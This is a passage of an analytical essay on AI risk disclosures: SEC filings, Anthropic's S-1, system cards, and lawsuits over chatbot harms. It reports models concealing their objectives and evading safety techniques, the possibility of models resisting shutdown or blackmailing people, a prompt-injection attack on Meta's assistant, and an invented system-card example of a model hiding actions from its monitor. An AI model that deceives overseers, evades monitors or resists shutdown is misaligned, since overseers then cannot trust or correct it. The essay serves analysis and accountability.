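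*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants chose an expert using star ratings from earlier clients. The expert estimated the value of two jars and earned 75 cents per client, plus another 50 cents if the client took jar A. Clients learned the true value of the jar they took but got only a rough indication of the other, so they could not easily tell whether the expert had misled them. Without disclosure, the ratings were enough to keep the experts honest, and they showed little bias. When clients knew about the 50 cents, the experts began to overstate jar A compared with jar B, so disclosure seems to have undone the effect of the ratings.

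Disclosure therefore seems most likely to make people less careful when they cannot avoid a conflict of interest and nobody can prove that they acted on it. If they can avoid the conflict, having to disclose it gives them a reason to do so, much as Proposition 65 gave manufacturers a reason to reformulate their products.

### What readers do with a warning

Readers rarely correct fully for an adviser's exaggeration, partly because a number stays in the mind even when people know they should ignore it. In an experiment that Cain ran with Don Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to get an artificially high answer, others that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and a third group that the number was random. The last group got a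 deliberately vague notice, modeled on a brokerage firm's boilerplate, that someone "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". The suggested numbers strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

This result suggests that more specific warnings may not solve the problem. The specific notices described which way the suggestion would push students, but not by how much. A warning about a power saw can be more useful because the user can keep the guard on without calculating anything.

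Readers may even take a warning as a sign of honesty. In *Disclosures About Disclosures*, Taha and Petrocelli (2015) found that people discounted advice more when the adviser also told them that the law required the disclosure. Disclosure can also reduce trust, as it did among clients in the first dot experiment. But distrust does not always protect the client. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow advice they had come to doubt, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decline quietly.

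People can also stop noticing a warning they see often, which psychologists call habituation. Experiments on advice are unlikely to detect this, because a participant in the coin study saw the same note at most six times, in large type and with money at stake. The cigarette warning that the Federal Trade Commission called overexposed is a likelier example. But people may also ignore a familiar warning because it carries no information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures became a weaker guide to later breaches after the SEC's 2011 guidance led companies to warn regardless of their exposure. Rewording such a warning or printing it in red might overcome habituation, but would not make it more informative.

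Whether a warning shifts blame from the company to the user is a separate question from whether anyone notices it. Clients in the dot experiment rated advisers who disclosed as less honest than those who didn't, at 3.0 on a five-point scale compared with 3.6. But they gave these ratings before they knew whether the advice had cost them anything. A proper test of blame would vary only whether there was a warning, and ask people who is responsible after someone has been hurt. The cigarette cases are not such a test, because jurors already blamed smokers before packs carried a label.

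### Outsiders who might have stepped in

Cain and Banker think disclosure may do the most harm by replacing efforts to remove conflicts of interest. A regulator who requires a notice can claim to have acted, and the industry can carry on much as before. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the business writer James Surowiecki wrote that full disclosure was popular on Wall Street because "it requires no substantive change".

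This worry has some history. In 2000, the SEC made accounting firms reveal how much their audit clients paid them for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after its auditor had failed to correct or expose errors of hundreds of millions of dollars in its reported profits. Eleven of the 16 stock analysts who followed Enron were still recommending its shares less than a month before the bankruptcy, and many banks that employed such analysts were also seeking business from the companies the analysts rated. Financial news channels responded by requiring analysts to disclose their conflicts of interest on air.

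But disclosure did not prevent stronger measures. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, calls disclosure the one constant among policies on conflicts of interest, yet it also mentions regulatory interventions that led accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. This history does not show whether those interventions would have come sooner, or gone further, if disclosure had not been available.

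Investors can also put pressure on a company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. This finding is compatible with two explanations. Investors may have allowed for the danger earlier, so that the share price was already lower before the incident. Or the warning may have made the incident seem ordinary, so that the share price fell less overall.

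### What happened when mines had to report their safety records

Field evidence from US mines shows that disclosure can reduce harm. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded through the Dodd-Frank Act, which required mine owners registered with the SEC to list severe safety citations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in their financial reports. If an inspector issued an order over an imminent danger, the company also had to file a separate notice within four business days.

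This information was already public. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had published a database of inspections, violations and injuries since 2000, but few people visited its website, and assembling a company's record from the database took some work. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore study what happened when the same facts reached a new audience. They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law.

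At the mines covered by the law, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries fell by 13%, relative to other mines. Labor productivity in coal mines fell by around 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some output to make the mines safer.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The two groups had followed similar trends since 2000. They had also reacted alike to a 2006 mine safety law that applied to every mine and, like the disclosure rule, followed fatal accidents, so public anger alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Inspectors could have helped companies by downgrading severe citations to minor ones, which did not have to appear in the reports, but minor citations did not increase. Mine operators supply their own injury data to the agency, so underreporting might explain part of the fall in injuries, but not the fall in citations, which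 inspectors write.

Investors seem to have applied the pressure. When a company filed a notice of an imminent danger order, its shares fell 0.41% on average. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment reacted most strongly.

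Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case from AI alongside the mines. Several AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. An outsider measured the gaps, and the providers did not choose which results to publish.

### Conditions for disclosure to work

The mine reports and the AI audit both described failures that had already occurred. Unlike a warning that accidents may happen, a list of citations can show whether a company has a worse record than its competitors. Both disclosures also used figures that let outsiders compare companies and check whether they improved. People who saw bad figures could penalize a company by selling its shares or, presumably, by switching to another AI provider.

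The effect seems weaker without the last of these conditions. Deck and Tracy review research on drug companies' payments to doctors. Disclosing the payments made patients more aware of them but no less likely to keep their appointments, and patients who have found a doctor have few easy ways to penalize that doctor. A federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments, and drug companies shifted toward larger payments to fewer doctors. Prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins did fall under a Massachusetts disclosure law.

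The audience also determines which harms a company discloses. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which tend to cost the company money, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. No single victim can easily hold a company to account for these societal harms, such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

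Publishing good figures can have bad effects even when the audience is powerful. New York and other states have published death rates for heart surgery, and Deck and Tracy cite one study that credits published rankings with lowering mortality. Another study found that surgeons protected their figures by choosing healthier patients. Those patients did no better as a result, and sicker patients did worse. A company that publishes test results can similarly improve its score by changing what it tests.

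### From one adviser to a whole company

The experiments on advice involved individuals who earned a few dollars and would never meet the person they misled. In a company, a lawyer may write the warning while an engineer or executive decides how much risk to take. Even if admitting a danger relieves the lawyer's conscience, the executive's decision may not change. The executive might still become more careless for a different reason, such as believing that the warning will protect the company in court, but the experiments with coin jars and dots can't test that.

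Cain suspected that groups might behave worse than individuals. In bargaining experiments, groups made lower offers than individuals, and they cooperated less after discussing the matter among themselves. Members who favor their own side may find it easier to justify misleading outsiders. But a company also has employees who can object, a reputation it may need for decades, and customers and regulators who talk to one another. The experiments don't show which influence is stronger.

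The mine study used data from real companies over several years, which makes it better evidence about how they behave. But throughout that period, federal officials inspected underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and they could fine companies or close mines. The 13% fall in injuries is the effect of adding disclosure to those inspections and penalties. It doesn't show what would happen if companies inspected themselves, or if a legislature accepted their reports in place of inspections.

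## Do AI system cards and prospectuses read like boilerplate?

The share of large US companies in the S&P 500 that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues cite these figures from the Conference Board, a business research group. The new warnings might reflect a real change in what these companies do, or their lawyers might have copied the wording from each other.

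Four questions help to separate useful text from boilerplate, in system cards as well as in securities filings:

- Is the passage about this company or model, or could a competitor print it unchanged?
- Does the company revise the wording when the risk changes?
- Does the passage contain a number or an admitted failure that could embarrass the company?
- Does the company commit itself to doing anything about the problem?

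A passage can be useful even if it contains no numbers and would apply equally to similar products. Ryobi's instruction to keep the guards on its saw is an example.

### Checking the warnings against real incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had disclosed AI risks before those risks led to harm. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They also gathered 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Only 2,230 incidents involved a company registered with the SEC. For 1,901 of these, the company had an annual report in force before the incident and filed another report afterwards.

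The researchers sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An incident counts as disclosed if the company's current risk factors mention that type of risk in connection with AI. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The researchers count this as disclosed because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned about harmful content from AI. That month, changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had no matching warning before or afterwards.

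| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies rarely changed a warning because of an incident. In 378 of the 845 cases with a warning before and after the incident, the company left it unchanged, and in another 368 it changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 incidents, about 1% of the 1,901, led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved. Companies reported a further 33 incidents themselves.

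In a January 2026 filing, Meta warned investors about security risks from AI agents, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. In April, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. Meta then revised the warning, but the revision was uninformative because it didn't acknowledge that the risk had become real.

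Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of AI system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on the system), but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. The researchers attribute the gap to whether anyone can make the company pay.

### How much the matching can prove

Even a very general warning can match an incident by type. In January 2023 Microsoft warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and the researchers count this as disclosing the risk that Bing Chat would make things up in long conversations. They checked 94 of the matched incidents more closely, using two AI models independently. Each model classified the warning as describing the harm in 89 cases, but one classified 43 of those warnings as either general statements about the company's AI or statements about another system. Most of the general ones came from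 Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

Only about half of the warnings in that sample dealt with the kind of AI system that caused the harm. If the sample is typical, between a fifth and a quarter of the 1,901 incidents came after such a warning, compared with the headline figure of 44.5%.

The 2% figure for harms to society depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of these harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then also counts as disclosing damage to public information. The researchers reject the broad categories for this reason. They are probably right, since a chatbot that gets a date wrong is a different problem from a search engine that takes readers away from newspapers. Even with the broad categories, companies disclosed harms to society less often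 than system failures, which they failed to disclose in 33% of cases.

Other weaknesses could make companies look worse than they are. The researchers counted only passages that mention AI or an AI technique, so they excluded general warnings about defective products. An undisclosed incident may also have been too small to matter to investors, who judge it against the size of the whole company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, which may mean it saw none of them as material. AI models also did most of the sorting, although they agreed closely with a human reader on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

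The researchers also tested whether companies' warnings matched their own incidents better than chance would predict. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within the same year and counted the matches again. Companies had disclosed 62% of system failures in advance, only slightly more than the 54% expected by chance. For harms to society, they had disclosed 1%, compared with 29% expected by chance, so companies seem to leave these harms out systematically.

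### Why the warnings arrived together

Microsoft warned about bias, privacy, security, inaccurate output and effects on employment in August 2018, but few companies followed at first. At the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 13% of the companies in the study disclosed any harm from AI. Two years later the share was 46%, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was 57%.

The study found 972 instances of a company first disclosing a new type of AI risk. More than a quarter fell in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season after ChatGPT had been available for a full year. Only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Companies were evidently responding more to something they all faced than to their own incidents.

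The warnings may still have substance, because many companies began to use chatbots and similar tools in 2023, which increased their exposure to AI risks. But investors learn little about one company from a warning that most of its competitors added in the same season. The same was true of the earlier warnings about hackers.

Tesla is the main exception. It had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% at Meta. In February 2021 it told investors that its vehicles had been in "accidents resulting in death or personal injury" and that it expected more. After a fatal crash the following year, it revised its warning to name its Full Self-Driving feature. Crashes have identifiable victims, who can sue or whose families can. Tesla's disclosures therefore fit the researchers' view that companies disclose the harms that someone can hold them accountable for.

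The study does not cover private companies, though OpenAI had more incidents in the databases than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private during the study period, so its prospectus gives a first look at how a frontier developer writes risk factors for the general public.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1, which a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. A later draft that circulated among investors had 80 pages on risk out of 261, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October ran to 335 pages. KSAT counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which went public in June.

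Anthropic amended the filing at least twice. The 2 November amendment proposed a Nasdaq listing but gave no price, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reported. The 10 November amendment set a range of $70 to $78 a share, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. Anthropic sold the shares above that range, at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

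Anthropic had a legal reason to be thorough, because the statutory safe harbor excludes initial public offerings. But SpaceX sold its shares under the same rules and used fewer than half as many pages. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said sprawling lists are common in these filings.

Many of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 would suit any technology company. Anthropic warned that it might lose key staff, fail to get enough computing power, suffer a data breach or lose one of the few customers that provide much of its revenue. More unusually, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization".

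### What has happened and what might

In the Funko and Facebook cases, US courts let investors sue over warnings that something might happen when it already had, so Anthropic needed to separate existing problems from future ones. The table draws on Nolan, CBS News, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based partly on reporting by Politico. A "misaligned" model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

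| Subject | What Anthropic reported as fact | What it described as possible |
|---|---|---|
| AI doing Anthropic's own work | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research | Misaligned models undermine that research or pass flaws on to later models |
| Safety testing | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | Anthropic becomes less able to measure whether its models are aligned |
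| Models acting on their own | Recent cybersecurity incidents | Models resist shutdown, blackmail people, enter other companies' systems or do harm at scale |
| Misuse by people | Attackers have used AI in high-profile cyberattacks | Even greater harm, for example through biology |
| Politics | Politicians, industry figures and regulators have criticized its public positions | Investigations, selective enforcement and lost government contracts |

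The most damaging admission is in the second row, where a company that uses safety as a selling point for its AI systems told investors that those systems are getting better at defeating some of its safety techniques. A lawyer is unlikely to have added that sentence merely because other companies had used it.

The wording in the third row matters legally. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI models had hacked into companies and government websites during tests in the months before the filing. After that, warning only that models "could" enter other companies' systems would be risky. Mentioning the incidents makes it harder for investors to argue that Anthropic presented the danger as hypothetical, though how well this protects the company depends on how fully the filing describes them.

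### Candid or repetitive?

The blogger thezvi, who read Anthropic's S-1 as closely as he reads model cards, calls S-1s "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thinks the important parts still deserve attention. He thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treating most alignment problems as routine, and playing down the danger "quite a lot".

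The sentence about existential risk supports thezvi's point about grammar. Anthropic wrote that the danger arises particularly if AI systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". It did not specify who would allow this, though Anthropic is one of the companies that decide how much autonomy AI systems get. According to Newsbeast, it also attributed the warning to researchers and policymakers. But thezvi's criticism doesn't fit Anthropic's description of its own research, where the company wrote that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and so clearly identified the models as its own.

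Others read the same pages as unusually frank. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever from a company going public. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was describing "not an ordinary technology risk" but a governance problem that could affect all of society. Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist quoted by KSAT, praised the openness that US markets demand, though that praise would apply to any prospectus.

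The findings of Allmendinger and colleagues give some support to the view that Anthropic was frank. At most 2% of the companies they studied disclosed harm to public information, disinformation and surveillance, or the concentration of power as AI risks. Anthropic warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and that authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance. It also described dangers to people outside the company, whereas companies in the study that disclosed the risk behind a safety failure usually warned only of harm to themselves. However, Anthropic was writing about AI in general in these passages, so investors learn little from them about what its own products might do.

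Both readings are partly right, because a warning can be specific about the kind of harm and vague about its size. In the passages reporters quoted, Anthropic explains how misaligned models could damage its safety research, but gives no probability, date or rate of failure. The closest it comes to giving a size is saying that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Investors learn from this that the loss could be enormous, but not how likely it is.

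OpenAI, which filed confidentially for its own offering in June, may provide a clearer test of originality. If it goes ahead with the offering and warns, in almost the same words as Anthropic, that its models do its safety research, the sentence will have become standard language for frontier developers. It would then be less useful for comparing the two companies, though copying would not make it false.

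### What system cards add

A prospectus covers a whole company, while a system card normally reports tests on a particular model. This makes a system card harder to copy from an earlier one, because a developer cannot reuse last year's score for a new model. Readers can also compare the new score with the old one.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes some of what developers already publish. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release a frontier model, they routinely report its scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering. These scores help outsiders judge how close AI is to automating its own development. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic also published detailed test results, including a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

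Such figures easily pass the specificity test, but they rarely embarrass the developer. A high software engineering score may be a warning to people who worry about AI developing itself, and it advertises the model to anyone who wants a programming tool. Scores can also stop being informative. Charnock and colleagues note that the strongest models may be close to the maximum on these two benchmarks. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, readers will learn as little from the scores as from a standard risk factor.

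Figures on failures and supervision would be more revealing. Charnock and colleagues are particularly concerned with models that developers use inside their own companies, where outsiders have little view of the risks. They propose that developers answer questions like these, in system cards or in reports to regulators:

- For how long do the models usually work without a person directing them?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
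- Has the developer tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it?
- What will the developer do if it sees worrying behavior?

The last of these calls for a planned response, which would turn a description of risk into something closer to a commitment. California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice already require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which details developers should disclose or make public.

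Charnock and colleagues also expect developers to have reasons for withholding information. Details of how a company uses its models could help competitors, and details of its safeguards could help attackers or even a misaligned model. Admitting that people review little of a model's work could draw regulators' attention. They suggest publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details privately to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it would make the public document vaguer. A sentence such as "we use our models for coding and monitor their outputs" could appear in any developer's system card.

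Outside testers can find problems that the developer missed. A researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Reports like these describe an embarrassing result together with the response to it, which the prospectus passages quoted so far do not.

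One published comparison suggests that model cards and securities filings neglect some of the same risks. Allmendinger and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that Rao and colleagues compared model cards with recorded incidents and found that developers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. In the SEC filings, companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. In most of these cases somebody else had misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements on Facebook with faked videos, and the victims bore the loss. Developers testing what a model can do may likewise give less thought to how criminals will use it.

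Repetition is harder to judge in a system card than in a risk factor. Printing the same description of a test for three models in a row may be good practice, because readers can compare results only if the test stays the same. Repeated interpretation is the concern. A developer that describes a risk as low in identical words after its test results have got much worse is writing boilerplate. A researcher could compare successive cards with the method Allmendinger and colleagues used for company filings, checking whether the developer left each paragraph unchanged, reworded it or added something about the new model.

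### Three passages compared

Three short examples show the differences. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" is a generic risk factor. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that misaligned models could undermine its safety research. The third example is the kind of result that system cards contain. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its own staff four times as productive on average.

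| | Microsoft's warning | Anthropic's S-1 | Mythos Preview result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular to the company or model? | No | To frontier developers | Yes |
| Revised as the risk changes? | No | Too early to judge | A new model needs a new measurement |
| Embarrassing number or admission? | No | An admission, but no number | A number, but also a selling point |
| Commitment to act? | No | No | No |

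Microsoft used its sentence in August 2018, when it was starting to build AI into many of its products, and again in January 2023, shortly before it put a chatbot into its search engine. A reader comparing the two filings could not have told from that sentence that anything had changed.

Anthropic's warning is much more informative. It describes work that the models already do and how their misbehavior could spread to later models, so a bank or a toymaker could not reuse it. But it gives investors no way to check next year whether the danger has grown, since "a large and growing share" would still be accurate if the share went from 50% to 95%.

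Readers can compare the productivity figure with the next model's. It also makes the S-1 warning more concrete, because a company whose researchers work four times as fast with a model's help depends heavily on that model. But the figure describes a benefit, so readers have to work out the risk themselves, and a customer might well see the figure as a reason to buy.

Anthropic does not commit to a response in any of the three passages. It promised elsewhere in the S-1 to keep testing models before release, but according to Newsbeast it added that it could not guarantee its measures would succeed.

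An invented system-card entry shows what a fuller disclosure could look like: "In 500 test runs, the model hid its actions from our monitor 15 times, compared with 4 times for the previous model. Until the rate is below 1 in 500, a person will review every change it makes to our training code." This entry meets all four criteria because it describes one model, shows a change, reports an unflattering result and states what the developer will do. It also proves that the developer knew about the problem and gives a future plaintiff an exact promise to compare with what the developer did.

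## Do courts accept AI companies' warnings as a defence?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a system card or a chatbot's terms of use can protect a developer from a claim for injury. Warnings did help OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia in 2025. The lawsuits over deaths have so far led to settlements and procedural rulings, but no decision on whether the companies' warnings are a valid defence.

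### How disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. She gave three separate grounds:

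- The summary was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through "actual malice", which a public figure must prove. (It means knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly ignoring whether it is.)
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had never asked for the retraction that Georgia requires before it allows punitive damages.

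OpenAI's disclaimers mattered to the first two grounds. Riehl had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew from experience that it can produce "flat-out fictional responses". According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was invented. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a disclaimer would be enough if the reader was new to chatbots and believed the answer.

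In deciding whether OpenAI was at fault, Cason counted the warnings among its efforts to prevent harm from errors, along with its work to make errors rarer. OpenAI's expert called these efforts industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. Cason found no case in which a publisher was negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake. That part of the ruling should reassure developers that publish their models' error rates, but it concerns the duties of publishers. In a product liability case, a claimant tries to prove, among other things, that the company knew of the danger.

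Cason had refused to dismiss the same lawsuit in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. By the time OpenAI won, the court had evidence about what Riehl had read and believed. A disclaimer may therefore win a case without sparing the company the expense of discovery. Baxter's warnings to investors did not spare it that expense either.

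A warning shown to the ChatGPT user defeated Walters's claim, even though Walters was not the user. This makes sense in defamation, where the harm depends on somebody believing the statement, but the reasoning doesn't extend to physical injury. If a chatbot encourages a user to attack a neighbor and the user does so, the neighbor is hurt whatever disclaimers the user saw.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

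Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued its developer, Character Technologies, and Google in federal court in Florida. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she argued that the companies should be strictly liable for failing to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, and that Character.AI was negligent in using "unreasonably dangerous designs".

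Character Technologies argued for dismissal mainly on free speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech organization FIRE. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google remained in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it took a substantial part in building the system.

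The surviving claims included design defect and failure to warn. Lawyers describe the ruling's scope differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says Conway rejected a blanket argument against applying product liability law to software, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says she left open whether this chatbot was a "product". She was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reported that the parties settled and that the court dismissed the case in January 2026. The case ended without a ruling on whether Character.AI had adequately warned Setzer or his mother.

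### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their first amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, claims design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

The design claim rests partly on safeguards that OpenAI already had. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, a law firm's account, says that ChatGPT automatically refused some requests, such as those that would infringe copyright, and that OpenAI could shut down dangerous conversations. The Raines say OpenAI used neither safeguard for their son. In the failure-to-warn claim, they say that OpenAI did not tell parents about dangers it knew of.

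OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death and that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. Much of its defense relies on the terms of use. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the terms forbade asking for advice about suicide or self-harm and told users not to rely on the output as their only source of facts. The terms also barred anyone under 18 and stated that use was "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by disguising what he wanted.

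OpenAI's clause about facts warns of inaccuracy, which was the danger in the Walters case, but the Raines' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted their son. The "sole risk" clause is meant to limit OpenAI's liability, but it doesn't tell users what could hurt them. A minor can usually back out of a contract, so a court might not hold the Raines' son to the terms.

The ban on self-harm requests is the closest parallel to Ryobi's instruction to leave the guards on its saw. But Ryobi was not present when Wilson Hood removed the guards, whereas ChatGPT took part in every conversation that broke OpenAI's rule, and the company could have programmed it to stop. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, made this point when he said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". California's jury instructions cover foreseeable misuse, and the ban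 shows that OpenAI foresaw this misuse.

The referrals to sources of help are better evidence for OpenAI, because Raine saw them while he was in danger. A jury could treat them as real warnings and the disguised requests as something like removing a safety guard from a machine. Or it could decide that continuing the same conversation after recommending a helpline is a design problem that another referral would not fix. OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with people under 18. The Raines may want to cite that change to show that a safer design was possible, but courts often restrict the use of later improvements to prove fault.

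Raine's case is still pending. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the terms of use in any of them. The age limit would not help OpenAI in most of the cases, because only two of the eight discussed in the request for coordination involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

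A safety message can itself become part of a legal claim. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT told him it was handing the conversation to a human when no human was there. If that is true, the message was worse than none, because it may have led him to expect help.

### Three texts that do different work

An injured user's case against an AI developer may depend on which of its cautions the developer relies on, though companies and reporters often call them all "warnings".

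| | Disclaimer in the chat | Terms of use | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to read it | The user, during use | Few users, though all must accept it | Researchers, reporters, some business customers |
| What the developer can argue | The user knew not to trust the answer | The user agreed to rules and limits | The developer tested the model and was open about the results |
| Position in court | Helped OpenAI defeat Walters's claim | Raised against the Raines, no ruling yet | No known ruling as a defense |
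| How a claimant can use it | The developer expected errors | The developer foresaw the forbidden use | The developer measured the danger before release |

A system card is the weakest of the three against an injured user. A warning has to reach somebody who can act on it, and a person who opens a chatbot for homework help will not first read a technical report on the model. The user also doesn't have to accept the card, so it cannot be a contract. The developer might argue that a better card would have changed nothing, because the user would not have read that one either. Mutual defeated the failure-to-warn claim over its painkiller this way, because the doctor had read neither the box label nor the insert. But the law expected the doctor to read them, and an injured user can answer that the warning belonged in the chat window.

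A system card may be a stronger defence when a business builds its own product on the model. That business chooses the model, can read the test results and can add safeguards, so the developer could argue that it warned the right party, much as a drug company warns a doctor. No court appears to have accepted this argument for a system card.

For a bystander, the card offers no basis for consent at all. Hood chose to use a saw after reading its labels. Someone whom a chatbot user stalks or attacks has chosen nothing, and would be in the same position if the developer had described the danger perfectly. Several cases now raise this problem:

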